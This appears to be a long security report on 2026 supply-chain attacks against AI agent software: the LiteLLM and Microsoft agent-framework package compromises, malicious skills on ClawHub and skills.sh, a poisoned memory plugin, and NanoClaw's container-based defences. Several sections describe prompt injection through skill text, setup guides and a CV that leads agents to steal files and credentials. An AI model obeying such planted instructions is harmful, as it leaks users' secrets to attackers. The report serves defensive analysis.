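LiteLLM replaced its credentials after March and began separating the steps of its pipeline. It also introduced short-lived publishing credentials and signed its container images. In October an attacker got in anyway, through a system LiteLLM had built for running agents. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, describe what happened:

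1. On 27 May a LiteLLM settings file appeared in a public repository. It contained the master key to the company's Agent Platform, an experimental system whose agents proposed code changes on GitHub. Staff removed the file and listed the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it.
2. On 10 October an attacker used the key to enter the platform and took the GitHub token stored there. The token came from the account of the organisation's owner, so it gave the attacker control of every repository.
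3. The attacker used this control to steal more credentials, including the tokens of two engineers.
4. On 21 October the attacker disabled the protections on the release system and pointed it at malicious code. One stolen token started the release and another approved it.

Releases normally needed approval from an account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. The company had relaxed this rule earlier that week to let any two engineers start and approve a release. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that an attacker with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway.

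The agents on the platform needed permission to propose changes in the repositories they worked on. If the token had been limited to that, leaking the master key would still have been a serious mistake, but the attacker would have had a much harder time reaching LiteLLM's users.

The malicious version stayed on PyPI for about 1 hour and 43 minutes. This time the attacker also poisoned the container image, which took almost an hour longer to remove because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to it. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the cloud security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models were accessible with stolen Amazon cloud credentials. Criminals use such accounts to run models at the victims' expense. By 26 October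 no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release. Martin describes the attacker as unidentified, though Australian police have charged two men they allege belong to TeamPCP, the group behind the March attack.

### Microsoft's official package

`agent-framework` is Microsoft's official Python package for building agents, so people usually install it by name. It contains little code of its own and mainly installs other packages. Microsoft writes on PyPI that it "contains all the core and optional packages".

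At 20:35 UTC on 17 November 2026, someone published a malicious version of agent-framework, 1.26.1. SafeDep's *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised Twice on PyPI* (2026) reports that the security company's automated analysis flagged it 22 minutes later. PyPI stopped offering that version, but the attacker could still publish and at 21:08 released 1.26.2, which SafeDep flagged within four minutes. According to Aikido's *Two malicious agent-framework releases hit PyPI in 33 minutes*, the exposure ended at roughly 21:20.

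The malware ran each time Python started. It stole credentials for Microsoft's Azure cloud and for the build services Azure DevOps and GitHub Actions, as *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) also reports. It sent the attacker both saved credentials and new tokens that it requested from these services.

On 18 November nobody knew how many people had installed the two versions. The package gets about 190,000 downloads a month, an average of about 200 every 45 minutes. The true figure could be quite different, because downloads vary through the day and some installations specify a fixed version, but it is probably far below LiteLLM's 119,000.

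PyPI's public records list a second maintainer for `agent-framework`, whose account was created on the day of the attack and could also publish five related packages. SafeDep suspects that this account uploaded the malware, but only an upload log could confirm this, and neither PyPI nor Microsoft had released one by 18 November. It was also unknown how the account got its rights. KBY Technologies' *Microsoft agent-framework PyPI Package Hijacked* noted on 22 November that Microsoft still hadn't explained the hijack. On 1 December, Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) reported that Microsoft advises rebuilding affected environments and renewing any credentials the malware may have exposed.

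In May, attackers had already hijacked `durabletask`, another official Microsoft package, which is used with Azure. They used stolen publishing credentials to upload three malicious versions within 35 minutes. StepSecurity reports that Microsoft confirmed the compromise and withdrew those versions. SafeDep found no evidence connecting the two attacks.

A company that reviews only the packages its developers request could easily have missed LiteLLM, because it was often installed as a dependency of another package. Approving packages by publisher would have let the malicious `agent-framework` through. Microsoft's name is a fair reason to expect that somebody maintains the code and will fix it, but it doesn't show who uploaded a particular version.

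### Why agent software is a valuable target

A program that connects an agent to models needs a key for each model provider. LiteLLM often has access to several of these keys and other sensitive settings, so one malicious release can steal them all. Agents also need credentials for whatever they act on, such as a mailbox, a database or a cloud account.

Trend Micro concludes that TeamPCP did not specifically target AI systems and reached LiteLLM because LiteLLM used Trivy. The October attacker showed more interest in AI. Jensen and Wang found that this attacker searched LiteLLM's own systems mainly for keys to model providers.

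Build pipelines make the problem worse because they often install fresh copies of packages and hold the credentials for publishing a company's own software. Aikido considers these pipelines the worst-affected systems in the November attack. PyPI describes a cycle in which attackers steal publishing credentials from one project's developers or pipeline, use them to poison that project's package, and steal more credentials from the people who install it.

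Agents can also install packages themselves, often without anyone reviewing each one. Each month, agents install about 70 packages on a typical computer at a large company and close to 350 on a developer's machine, according to Bloom Security research described by Adebayo (2026) in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*. The real totals are higher because these figures exclude transitive dependencies. Bloom studied dozens of organisations and has a commercial interest in the risk it measures. Attackers have also published malicious skills and plugins made specifically for agents.

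### The chance that at least one package turns malicious

Suppose each package in a framework has the same chance, *p*, of having a malicious release in a given year, and that the packages are independent of each other. The chance that one package stays clean is 1 − *p*. The chance that all *n* packages stay clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance of at least one malicious release is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

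The table gives the result for two assumed values of *p*.

| Number of packages | If *p* is 0.1% | If *p* is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.2% | 0.12% |
| 70 | 6.8% | 0.7% |
| 500 | 39% | 4.9% |

Both values of *p* are assumed rather than measured, so the percentages are not forecasts. They show why a long dependency list increases risk even if each package is very safe. Some developers, including those of the small agent NanoClaw, have responded by cutting dependencies.

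A malicious release harms a company only if the company installs it. Suppose a company uses 500 packages, *p* is 0.1%, and each malicious release stays available for 2 hours and 32 minutes, as LiteLLM's did in March. If the company installs the newest version of everything once a day, at a random time, it has about an 11% chance of installing any particular malicious release. Its chance of installing at least one over the year is about 5%, instead of 39%. If it updates once a month, that chance falls to about 0.2%. A pipeline that installs the newest versions every hour would install every such release, so its chance stays at 39%.

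The assumption of independence is unrealistic, because packages share maintainers, publishing accounts and build tools. TeamPCP used credentials from the Trivy attack to publish malicious JavaScript packages, and in one case infected 28 packages from a single publisher in under a minute. A second LiteLLM *Security Update* (2026) describes a campaign in May that poisoned over 170 JavaScript packages and two Python ones, including the official package of the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM was unaffected because it contacts Mistral's service directly instead of using that package.

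Because of these connections, a company should expect fewer separate incidents than the simple formula implies, but some of them will involve many packages at once. Suppose one account controls all 500 packages, and an attacker who takes it over poisons them all. With the same 0.1% risk for each package, the chance of at least one malicious release would be only 0.1%, but all 500 would turn malicious together. Real packages fall somewhere between this case and full independence.

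It is also unrealistic to assume that every package carries equal risk. A package with millions of users and access to valuable keys is more attractive to attackers than one that formats dates, and some projects protect their publishing credentials much better than others. Attackers poisoned LiteLLM twice in seven months, which would be very unlikely if its yearly risk were 0.1%.

### Which defences would have helped

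The table compares the main package defences in the three attacks, from the point of view of a company that uses the package.

| Defence | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October | `agent-framework`, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, older version of the package | Yes | Yes | Yes, but related packages could still change |
| Existing lockfile with hashes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Three-day delay before installing new releases | Yes | Yes | Yes |
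| Private mirror with only reviewed versions | Yes, if reviewers had not yet approved the release | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
| Software inventory | Only for finding affected systems | Only for finding affected systems | Only for finding affected systems |
| Signed publishing | Partly | No | Only if Microsoft had already used it |

Pinning means requesting one exact version of a package instead of the newest. It is simple and would have kept out all three malicious releases, but pinning only the packages a project names leaves the packages they depend on (transitive dependencies) free to change. Someone who pinned `agent-framework` to the clean version 1.26.0 would still have received the newest compatible releases of four related packages. The suspicious account could publish new releases of all four, and still could on 18 November. None of the four had been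 updated since the account was created, so nobody was harmed this way, but the pin would not have prevented it.

A lockfile closes this gap, and its hashes (file fingerprints) also protect against changes to an existing version. When TeamPCP attacked Trivy's add-on for GitHub Actions, it repointed 76 of the 77 version labels to malicious code. A pipeline that had used the same label safely for months would then have received malware. PyPI therefore advises projects to identify such components by hash instead of by label. It also warns that `pip freeze`, a common command for recording installed versions, doesn't create a secure lockfile because it leaves out the hashes.

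A lockfile doesn't help a developer who updates it during an attack, but a delay keeps new releases out even when the developer asks for the latest version. PyPI gives the example of a three-day delay, which would have avoided all three attacks because PyPI blocked their releases in under three hours. Someone still has to find the malware before the delay ends. In March, people found it because a bug crashed a computer, and quieter malware might have gone unnoticed for more than three days. The November attack is more encouraging, since automated scanners found both releases within minutes, without relying on a victim to notice them.

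Delays also hold back urgent security fixes. PyPI recommends combining delays with a tool that scans for known vulnerabilities, and notes that two popular update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the delay for security updates by default. The trade-off is difficult for a fast-moving agent project such as OpenClaw.

A private mirror is a company's own copy of a package index. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, from LiteLLM's competitor Mozilla.ai, recommends one that offers only versions the company has vetted. Unlike a lockfile, such a mirror can also cover packages an agent decides to install while working, provided that network rules block the public index. But someone has to vet the releases, because a mirror that copies them automatically can keep malware after the original has been removed. Malicious Trivy container images reached third-party mirrors in March.

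An inventory can reduce the time an attacker has to use stolen credentials, though it doesn't stop an installation. It works less well for build pipelines, which may install a package for a few minutes and then delete the environment. The package would never appear in an inventory of the finished product, even though its malware could already have stolen the pipeline's secrets. LiteLLM therefore published scripts that search pipeline logs for the malicious versions.

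### Signed publishing and the npm flaw

The most elaborate of these defences is meant to show where a release came from. With Trusted Publishing, a project's maintainers tell PyPI which build pipeline may publish their package. The pipeline receives a short-lived token for each release, so the project doesn't need a permanent one. PyPI can also attach a signed record, called an attestation, that lets users check whether the release came through the usual pipeline.

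LiteLLM had not yet adopted Trusted Publishing in March. If it had, the malicious scanner would have had no permanent PyPI credential to steal, and the two releases would have lacked the usual attestation. But the scanner shared an environment with the publishing step and might have been able to request a short-lived token itself. The November malware requested such tokens from its victims' build services. Trusted Publishing therefore works best when the publishing step is isolated from the rest of the pipeline.

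It gave LiteLLM's users no protection in October. LiteLLM wrote afterwards that its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malware. The signature was genuine and correctly identified the pipeline, but the attacker controlled the pipeline by then. Mozilla.ai writes that no maintainer of its own package holds a PyPI token, so a compromised developer account can't publish malware. The October attack is a counterexample, since the attacker used developers' GitHub accounts to operate the pipeline itself.

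In the Microsoft case, a missing attestation wouldn't have exposed the malicious releases, because the last genuine release didn't have one either. SafeDep found that recent genuine releases had consisted of an installable package and an archive of the source code, while each malicious release had only the installable package. A careful reviewer could have noticed this, but ordinary installation tools don't check for it.

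The system that issues publishing rights can also have flaws. In October 2026 Adebayo reported one that Bloom Security had found in Trusted Publishing on npm, the main index of JavaScript packages. The system recognised a trusted repository by its name rather than its permanent identification number. Names can change hands, so an outsider who obtained the right one might have been able to publish malicious versions without stealing credentials. GitHub, which runs npm, released a fix on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom reported the problem.

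Bloom identified over 1,500 packages that were open to attack, though not necessarily malicious, with more than 10 million downloads between them. Most were probably obscure, since they averaged fewer than 7,000 lifetime downloads each, whereas LiteLLM gets at least 15 million a week. Obscure packages can still matter when agents choose what to install, and Bloom says it blocked a customer's agent from installing one of these.

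### Limiting what a malicious package can take

Even a company that uses all these defences may eventually install a malicious release, so it also needs to limit what the release can reach. In April, after attackers compromised the JavaScript package Axios, Microsoft (2026) advised companies to restrict the secrets available in their pipelines. If a test job holds no cloud credentials, malware running in it cannot steal them from the job. Egress control can also help by stopping stolen data from reaching the attackers. The March malware sent its data to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own. A person reading the logs might have missed it, but a strict list of permitted addresses would have blocked it.

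Removing the poisoned package isn't enough. Microsoft warned that container images and other products of an affected pipeline may also be unsafe, and told companies to rebuild them. Stolen credentials also keep working until someone cancels them, and companies have struggled to cancel them all. Aqua replaced its credentials over several days and may have exposed the new ones. LiteLLM had listed its leaked master key for cancellation more than four months before an attacker used it. After the October attack, LiteLLM stopped trying to judge which credentials were at risk and began revoking every token for every internal system and supplier.

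## Third-party skills and plugins for agents

The attacks on LiteLLM and Microsoft Agent Framework used ordinary packages, which companies already know how to list and scan. Agents also accept skills and plugins, which are harder to check, and attackers used both in 2026. A skill can change what an agent does without containing any code, and a plugin can run inside the framework with all of the framework's access.

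### How add-ons differ from ordinary packages

VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, explains that a skill's instructions are in a text file that the agent reads when it needs the skill. A skill for the analyst's weather task could consist of three sentences on which service to ask, how to format the reply and where to save it. If an attacker added a fourth sentence telling the agent to send a private file somewhere, a scanner looking for malicious code would find none, because the agent would write and run the command itself.

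Skills can also depend on ordinary packages. Slides from KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, show a skill that requires an access token and several packages, some specified only by a version range. A lockfile made for the framework would not cover these packages.

An OpenClaw plugin is an npm package with an extra settings file. It can add tools and commands, react to events and bundle its own skills. A scanner can examine a plugin's code, but native plugins run inside the gateway and can read the gateway's messages and credentials. OpenClaw acknowledges that users have to trust any native plugin they install, and notes that the same is true of Hermes Agent.

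### Malicious skills on ClawHub

ClawHub is the public marketplace for OpenClaw add-ons. In early February 2026 the security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found that 341 (12%) were malicious. An OpenClaw agent did the analysis, and Koi researcher Oren Yomtov validated every finding. False alarms are therefore unlikely, but the agent may have missed some malicious skills.

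Koi attributes 335 of the 341 to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The skills had professional-looking documentation that disguised malware as a "prerequisite" to install first. On Macs, the malware was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month to steal passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Trend Micro found a variant that also took files from the user's desktop and documents folders. Infection also began with an ordinary-looking skill file.

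The other six skills used different methods. Two contained working code with a hidden backdoor that opened during normal use. Another, disguised as a weather tool, sent OpenClaw's file of stored secrets to an outside address.

Other counts from the same weeks differ. OpenSourceMalware recorded 28 malicious skills published between 27 and 29 January, and another 386 between 31 January and 2 February. Adding these to Koi's total would probably count many skills twice, because both investigations traced skills to the same server. Bitdefender classed about 17% of the skills it analysed as malicious, according to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

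By 16 February, Koi's count of malicious skills had more than doubled to 824, but ClawHub had grown to over 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen below 8%. The share may have been even lower, since the 824 could include skills that ClawHub had already removed.

These percentages don't measure a user's chance of installing malware. Many of the malicious listings were near-copies with random letters at the end of their names, so attackers could raise the count by uploading more. The counts also don't show how many people installed one. Most of the skills were aimed at consumers, particularly cryptocurrency traders, but 17 claimed to connect agents to Google Workspace, which many companies use for mail and documents.

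### Cloned skills on skills.sh

The security company Zenity found a slower attack on skills.sh, a marketplace that the cloud company Vercel runs. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces it to one GitHub account. On 2 July 2026, the attacker copied all the source code of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, under a very similar name. The copied skills were harmless when skills.sh first showed installs on 5 July. The attacker added malicious instructions on 11 July, and the skills kept appearing among the marketplace's most popular until Zenity noticed them on 1 August. Vercel and GitHub removed them within 12 hours of Zenity's report.

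The main skill files still described legitimate tasks. The attacker put the malicious instructions in a separate setup guide, which the agent would open only if it needed to install Paperclip. Other skills in the family led the agent to that guide without containing the instructions, so someone who reviewed only one skill's main file could have found nothing wrong. The guide directed the agent to download the malware from the attacker's server, and the malware searched up to 127 locations for login keys, cloud credentials and the settings of AI coding tools.

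The skills reached more than 1.7 million installs in total, but that isn't the number of victims, as The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* also stresses. Zenity doesn't know how many people the attack harmed, because skills.sh counts installs instead of users and the total adds up several related skills. On 11 July the leading skill showed 7,800 installs and all six together showed 46,600, so the six must have had almost identical counts. Most users probably installed the whole set at once, in which case there were closer to 300,000 separate installations. Some of those took place before the skills became malicious, and some agents would never have opened the setup guide.

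The same attacker also published two PyPI packages with similar malware. Researchers caught the first in under two hours and the second in under one hour, while the skills stayed malicious for three weeks. This suggests that malicious text is harder to detect than malicious code, though PyPI may also have had more people and automated tools watching it.

Zenity found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills and hundreds of reserved but empty package names, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. Removing a skill from the marketplace doesn't remove it from users' machines, so anyone who installed one has to delete it themselves.

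### The MemTensor compromise

The attackers on ClawHub and skills.sh published their own add-ons, but in September 2026 an attacker took over a legitimate one from MemTensor, which develops MemOS, an open-source memory system for language models and agents. *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack* (Zanki, 2026) reported on 23 September that malware had appeared in MemTensor's plugin for OpenClaw and in a related Python package, MemoryOS.

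Versions 0.1.21, 0.1.23 and 0.1.25 of the plugin were malicious, with clean versions in between. Only one version of MemoryOS, 2.0.34, was malicious. SafeDep found that the attacker had obtained the tokens for publishing both packages by changing MemTensor's build pipeline, according to The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026). Antipov (2026), in the Russian news report *Один червь одновременно захватил npm и PyPI*, adds that nobody had confirmed how the attacker gained permission to change the pipeline.

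Blocking the scripts that packages run during installation, as some companies do, would not have helped here because the malware ran later. In the plugin, it started whenever the OpenClaw gateway started and each time the agent searched its memory. In the Python package, it started when a program loaded the library.

Because it ran inside the agent, the malware had access to the gateway's environment, the settings that a program receives when it starts, which often include passwords and access tokens. The plugin also passed it the text of the user's prompt at every memory lookup. A memory plugin normally sees prompts because it has to find relevant memories before the model answers. If Dana in human resources had asked an agent with this plugin to draft the dismissal letter, the malware could have received her request. OpenClaw's sandbox would not have prevented this because it doesn't cover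 plugins.

The malware also searched the machine for credentials to cloud services, code repositories and package indexes. It could use stolen publishing tokens to insert itself into more packages, but by 28 September researchers had confirmed it only in the two from MemTensor. Both indexes had withdrawn the malicious versions by then. As with Microsoft's package, approving software by publisher would have let the malware in, while pinning packages to fixed versions would have kept it out.

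### Scanning and moderation on ClawHub

OpenClaw first responded to malicious skills by having VirusTotal scan everything published on ClawHub. A language model reads the whole skill, starting with the instructions, and summarises what the skill does. OpenClaw said ClawHub would approve skills with a benign verdict, attach a warning to suspicious ones and block malicious ones. It would also rescan every active skill daily, which could catch one that changed after publication, as the Paperclip clones did. OpenClaw admitted that malicious instructions in plain language wouldn't match any virus signature.

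ClawHub has since built a broader audit, described in OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, that combines outside scanners with ClawScan, the project's own system. ClawScan mainly checks whether a skill's instructions and the access it requests fit its stated purpose. For example, a skill for publishing articles may reasonably need an account password, but a weather skill does not need one. The audit gives each release a status, such as "Pass", "Review" or "Malicious", and a separate risk level that reflects how much power the release would have when used as intended.

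This approach suits text-only skills better than searching for known malware does. In March, ClawScan used a small OpenAI model to assess ClawHub's *Openclaw Genie* (2026), an instruction-only skill. The model rated it benign with high confidence but flagged its example commands for downloading and running scripts. However, a language model can misjudge text, and an attacker could write a skill to mislead both the scanner and the agent.

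OpenClaw's documentation admits several other limits:

- A user may be able to install a skill, with a warning, while a scan is pending or out of date.
- The command for verifying an installed skill retrieves ClawHub's verdict on the published version. It doesn't check whether the files on the user's computer still match.
- The public audit page leaves out findings in which the scanners have low confidence.
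- One scanner can't inspect compiled Python files, so ClawHub rejects skills that contain them until the scanner's developers fix this.

Plugin audits can be incomplete. ClawHub's *OpenClaw Memory System* (2026), a November listing for a memory plugin, showed one scanner's results as pending and another scan as failed. It still gave an overall assessment, which advised users to review the plugin before installing it.

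As a further check, signed-in users can report unsafe listings, and OpenClaw's moderators can hide a listing, block its installation or ban the publisher (OpenClaw, *Moderation and Account Safety*). However, users often report a skill only after someone has installed it. Malicious skills also kept appearing after scanning began. In June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported several more, including two that stole data from Macs. These cases are evidence that scanning misses some malicious skills, but they don't show how many it stops.

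### Permissions for each skill

One proposed remedy is to require every skill to declare the files, network addresses and credentials it needs, and have the framework block access to everything else. Skills on ClawHub already declare some of their needs, and the audit checks whether these are reasonable. But a declaration restricts a skill only if the framework enforces it. Unit 42 found no isolation between a skill and the agent's authority, so a malicious skill can act through any account the agent is logged in to.

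Enforced permissions would have worked well against the fake weather tool. If its script had run in a sandbox that allowed only a connection to the weather service, it could not have read OpenClaw's secrets or sent them elsewhere. Enforced permissions would have done less against ClawHavoc, because users who followed its instructions ran the malware themselves, outside any sandbox.

Text-only skills are the hardest case because they contain no program to sandbox. The framework can detect that the agent is trying to send an email, but it can't determine whether the user or the skill caused this, because the user's request and the skill's text are in the same prompt.

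Suppose the analyst's agent uses a text-only weather skill, which declares access to the weather service, and a mail skill, which declares access to the analyst's mailbox. To email the forecast to a colleague, the session needs both permissions. A malicious sentence in the weather skill could then make the agent forward private mail, using access that only the mail skill had declared.

A framework could prevent this by giving each skill a separate agent with its own prompt and permissions. The weather agent would have no mailbox access and would pass only the forecast to the mail agent. The forecast could still carry an injected instruction unless the framework accepted only simple values, such as seven temperatures. This design resembles the separate stages that Wang and Zheng describe, and many tasks are as hard to split between agents as they are to split into stages.

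A company also has to decide how many skills should share a sandbox.

| One sandbox for each | What it separates | Effect on a malicious text-only skill | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | One skill's scripts from another's | None, unless each skill also has its own agent | Skills that work together have to pass data between sandboxes |
| Session | One conversation from another | Limits the damage to what that session can reach | All skills in the session share its access |
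| Trust level | Reviewed skills from unreviewed ones | Keeps it away from sensitive data if the company has classified it correctly | A skill can change after review |

A sandbox for each session is the best starting point, because it limits the agent's commands whatever text prompted them. The company can use trust levels to keep unreviewed skills out of sessions with sensitive data. Each review should apply to one exact version, since anyone who approved the Paperclip clones on 5 July would have read harmless text. Even an unchanged version is unsafe if it directs the agent to download a program, because an attacker can change the program later. Egress control can block that download.

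None of these arrangements would have contained the MemTensor plugin, because it ran in the gateway. Moving plugins into separate processes could keep the gateway's credentials away from them, but a memory plugin would still need to read prompts, and some also need to add text to them. According to ClawHub's *ClawXMemory*, an audit of a different memory plugin, that plugin works only if the user lets it insert text into prompts, which OpenClaw otherwise blocks. An attacker who compromised such a plugin could misuse access that the user had good reason to grant.

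A plugin can loosen the limits on the agent. ClawHub's *mnemospark* warns that a plugin for cloud storage and payments automatically changes OpenClaw's rules for running commands. A company therefore limits the risk from native plugins mostly by controlling which ones it installs. OpenClaw lets the company restrict which plugins can load, fix their versions, and run its own check before each installation, but the company still has to review the code.

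## NanoClaw: less code and a container for each agent

NanoClaw is an open-source agent that does much the same work as OpenClaw, but it has far less code and runs every agent in a container by default. Gavriel Cohen, a former programmer at the website company Wix, wrote it after trying OpenClaw at the marketing agency he ran with his brother Lazer. Cohen told Software Engineering Daily that OpenClaw managed the agency's sales so well that it was soon doing an employee's job. But it was also saving every message from all his WhatsApp groups in plain text, although he had connected it to only one group. He also found one of his own outdated packages among its dependencies, according to The New Stack's *NanoClaw's answer to OpenClaw is minimal code, maximum isolation*. He began writing NanoClaw on 29 January 2026 (Fortune, 2026).

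### Cohen's argument

Cohen (2026) argues in *Don't trust AI agents* that people should treat any agent as potentially malicious. An injected instruction or a mistake by the model can turn the agent against its owner at any time, so the owner needs protection that holds even when the agent tries to get around it. He considers a list of permitted commands inside the agent's own software too weak for this, and OpenClaw's record supports him. The operating system can enforce a limit from outside the agent, whatever the agent does.

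The owner then has to trust the software that sets up the limit, and Cohen thinks somebody should be able to read all of it. People trust Chromium, the browser code behind Chrome, despite its 35 million lines, because Google has a process for reviewing it. Most open-source projects have no such process and depend on being small enough for outsiders to check. In Cohen's view, OpenClaw was neither properly reviewed nor small enough to check, because its developers wrote some 400,000 lines in weeks. He adds that someone who uses only two of its integrations still has the code for all the others.

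The argument is strongest for software that can reach everything its owner can, because one overlooked flaw may expose all of it. Having fewer dependencies also lowers the chance that one of them turns malicious.

### How NanoClaw works

A single program, the host process, runs on the owner's machine outside any container. When Dana in human resources messages her agent on Slack, the host checks that she is allowed to message it and writes her message to a database file that serves as the agent's inbox. If no container is running for that conversation, the host starts one. A program inside the container passes the message to a coding agent, normally Anthropic's Claude Code, and writes the answer to a second file, the outbox. The host collects the answer and delivers it only to chats on the agent's approved list.

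Inside the container, the agent can access a folder for the conversation, read-only program code, and the workspace of its "agent group". An agent group is what most people would call one agent. It has its own instructions, memory and files, and may hold many conversations. An administrator can mount more folders, but only from a list that no container can reach, and NanoClaw always blocks folders that normally hold login keys.

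Passwords and access tokens stay on the host in a separate program called OneCLI, which adds the right credential to each web request after the request leaves the container. An administrator can also require approval for particular requests. Cohen's example is an agent that may read his email but needs approval to send or delete anything.

The containers need a fair amount of memory. Cohen's team found that a machine with 16 processors and 64 GB of memory could run about 200 at once, while one with 2 processors and 8 GB could run eight or ten.

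### What a compromised agent can reach

NanoClaw's *Security model* starts from the assumption that prompt injection will eventually succeed. Suppose a job applicant hides an instruction in a CV, and Dana's agent obeys it. Luis in sales has a separate agent group on the same installation. With the default settings, the attacker would get these results:

| What the attacker tries | Result |
|---|---|
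| Copy passwords and access tokens | Fails, because the container holds only placeholders |
| Read Luis's files or conversations | Fails, because his group has a separate workspace |
| Change the agent's own permissions | Fails, because the agent can't write to that file |
| Add an MCP server to the container | Waits for an administrator's approval |
| Read Dana's other conversations with this agent | Succeeds |
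| Use Dana's mailbox through OneCLI | Succeeds, unless the mailbox requires approval |
| Send Dana's dismissal letter to an outside website | Succeeds, because the container has internet access |
| Leave instructions for later conversations | Succeeds, because the agent can write to its own memory |

An earlier version of NanoClaw's *Security model* described the blast radius as one session. The current version describes it as the whole agent group, because all sessions in a group share a workspace. If Dana and Luis used the same agent, they would have separate containers, but Luis's container could still retrieve the transcript of Dana's conversation. A company therefore has to give them separate agent groups. This is simpler than running two OpenClaw gateways, though a flaw in the host process could still expose both employees.

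NanoClaw's egress lockdown option restricts a container's outbound traffic to OneCLI's gateway. It is off by default because it breaks tools that need a direct connection. Releasebot's *NanoCo Release Notes* (2026), which reprints the project's announcements, shows that until a November test release, turning lockdown on did not affect agents already running.

A flaw in the shared kernel could let an attacker out of a container, so Cohen's claim in February that an agent can't escape "regardless of configuration" is too strong. Anthropic rates Docker containers' strength as "setup dependent" and rates gVisor and virtual machines higher. NanoClaw's setup is strict, with no administrator rights and no way to gain them. In March, Docker announced a partnership to run NanoClaw in Docker Sandboxes, a product with extra hardening. But NanoClaw's hardening guide stated in October that the project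 had no microVM or other alternative to ordinary containers.

### The line and dependency counts

On 1 November 2026, NanoClaw's website compared the two projects as follows:

| | NanoClaw | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of TypeScript code | About 29,300 | 434,453 |
| TypeScript files | 200 | 3,680 |
| Direct dependencies | 12 | 70 |
| Time to understand | An afternoon | 1–2 weeks |

The OpenClaw column may be out of date, because its dependency count is almost the same as the one Cohen gave in February, and OpenClaw's version 2.0 has since made thousands of changes. The comparison also favours NanoClaw because it leaves out NanoClaw's chat adapters. According to NanoClaw's guide for contributors, the main code contains no adapter for Slack, WhatsApp or any other specific service, and users add the ones they want. Cohen would reply that this is the point of the design, but a company that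 uses Slack still has to review the Slack adapter. Adapters accounted for a quarter of OpenClaw's security advisories up to April.

Some reports give OpenClaw far more than 70 dependencies. In February, for example, VentureBeat wrote that it had "hundreds". The larger figure most likely includes transitive dependencies. NanoClaw's 12 dependencies also bring in other packages, so comparing that number with OpenClaw's hundreds would be misleading.

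### From 500 lines to 29,300

NanoClaw has grown quickly since its release:

| Date in 2026 | Approximate lines of code |
|---|---|
| Early February | 500 |
| 28 February | 3,000 |
| March | 4,000 |
| 1 November | 29,300 |

The first figure comes from VentureBeat and covers only the "core logic", so some of the apparent growth in February comes from a change in what people counted. The next two are Cohen's, from his article and NanoClaw's launch on Product Hunt. The code has grown about sevenfold since March.

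Counting tokens, the fragments of text that models process, gives a similar result. *The AI agent that keeps itself in a box* (2026) reported on 1 March that the code came to about 35,000 tokens. That was 17% of what Claude Code could take in at once, so a user could ask an AI to read the whole project and answer questions about it. The contributors' guide now gives about 226,000 tokens. The project publishes this number on a coloured badge. According to *Badge that shows how well your codebase fits in an LLM's context*, the badge turns red at 70% of a model's limit, which is set to 200,000 tokens by default. NanoClaw now exceeds 200,000 tokens, though some newer models accept more.

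The growth weakens the claim that anyone can check NanoClaw in an afternoon. VentureBeat put an audit of the original 500 lines at about eight minutes, or roughly 60 lines a minute. At that speed, which is very fast for a security review, 29,300 lines would take almost eight hours and OpenClaw's 434,453 would take about 116. A company's security team could still read all of NanoClaw carefully in a few weeks. But it would then have to review every update too, and the project has grown even though its maintainers accept only fixes and simplifications into the main code.

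Some of the new code makes NanoClaw safer. For example, Cohen told Software Engineering Daily that NanoClaw lacked a way to require approval for messages between agents, and it now has one. But adding protections like this makes the code harder to read, so the developers have to trade off Cohen's two aims, safety and readability.

### Whether less code is safer

Line counts are a poor measure of safety, because a single line can contain a serious flaw. For example, NanoClaw's host saves incoming attachments in a folder that the agent controls. Without a check, a compromised agent could redirect those files elsewhere on the machine. The developers added that check, which made the program longer but safer.

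The November test release fixed other weak defaults. The part of NanoClaw that receives messages from web services had been accepting connections from other machines. By default, it now accepts them only from the machine it runs on. The release also added a check that Google Chat messages come from the owner's Chat app.

Cohen's best reply is that small code is easier to check, which doesn't mean it is already safe. This is reasonable, but the benefit depends on someone competent reading the code. His Chromium example also shows that a good review process can make up for a codebase's large size.

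### Code that the count leaves out

NanoClaw is small partly because, as Cohen writes, it relies heavily on Anthropic's Agent SDK, a package built around Claude Code, to manage sessions and shorten long conversations. *Inside Claude Code* describes how Claude Code's source code became public when Anthropic accidentally included a key to it in a release. OpenLAIR counted about 405,500 lines in that code. With NanoClaw's own 29,300, the total is 434,800, almost exactly the same as OpenClaw's. The match is a coincidence, and OpenClaw also depends on code outside its own count, but it shows how much the comparison depends on which code is counted. The container image also includes Chromium, according to NanoClaw's *Container lifecycle*, and Chromium has millions of lines of its own.

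However, Claude Code and Chromium run inside the container. NanoClaw is designed on the assumption that an attacker may control everything there, so a flaw in either program should give the attacker little more than a successful prompt injection would. A company can therefore focus its review on what runs outside the container: the host process, its packages and chat adapters, OneCLI, Docker and the kernel.

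This protects the host machine well, but Dana's data less well. A malicious release of Claude Code could read everything in her agent's workspace and, without lockdown, send it anywhere. NanoClaw reduces this risk by pinning Claude Code to an exact version. It also waits three days before installing new releases of the host's packages, a delay that would have avoided the attacks on LiteLLM and Microsoft Agent Framework.

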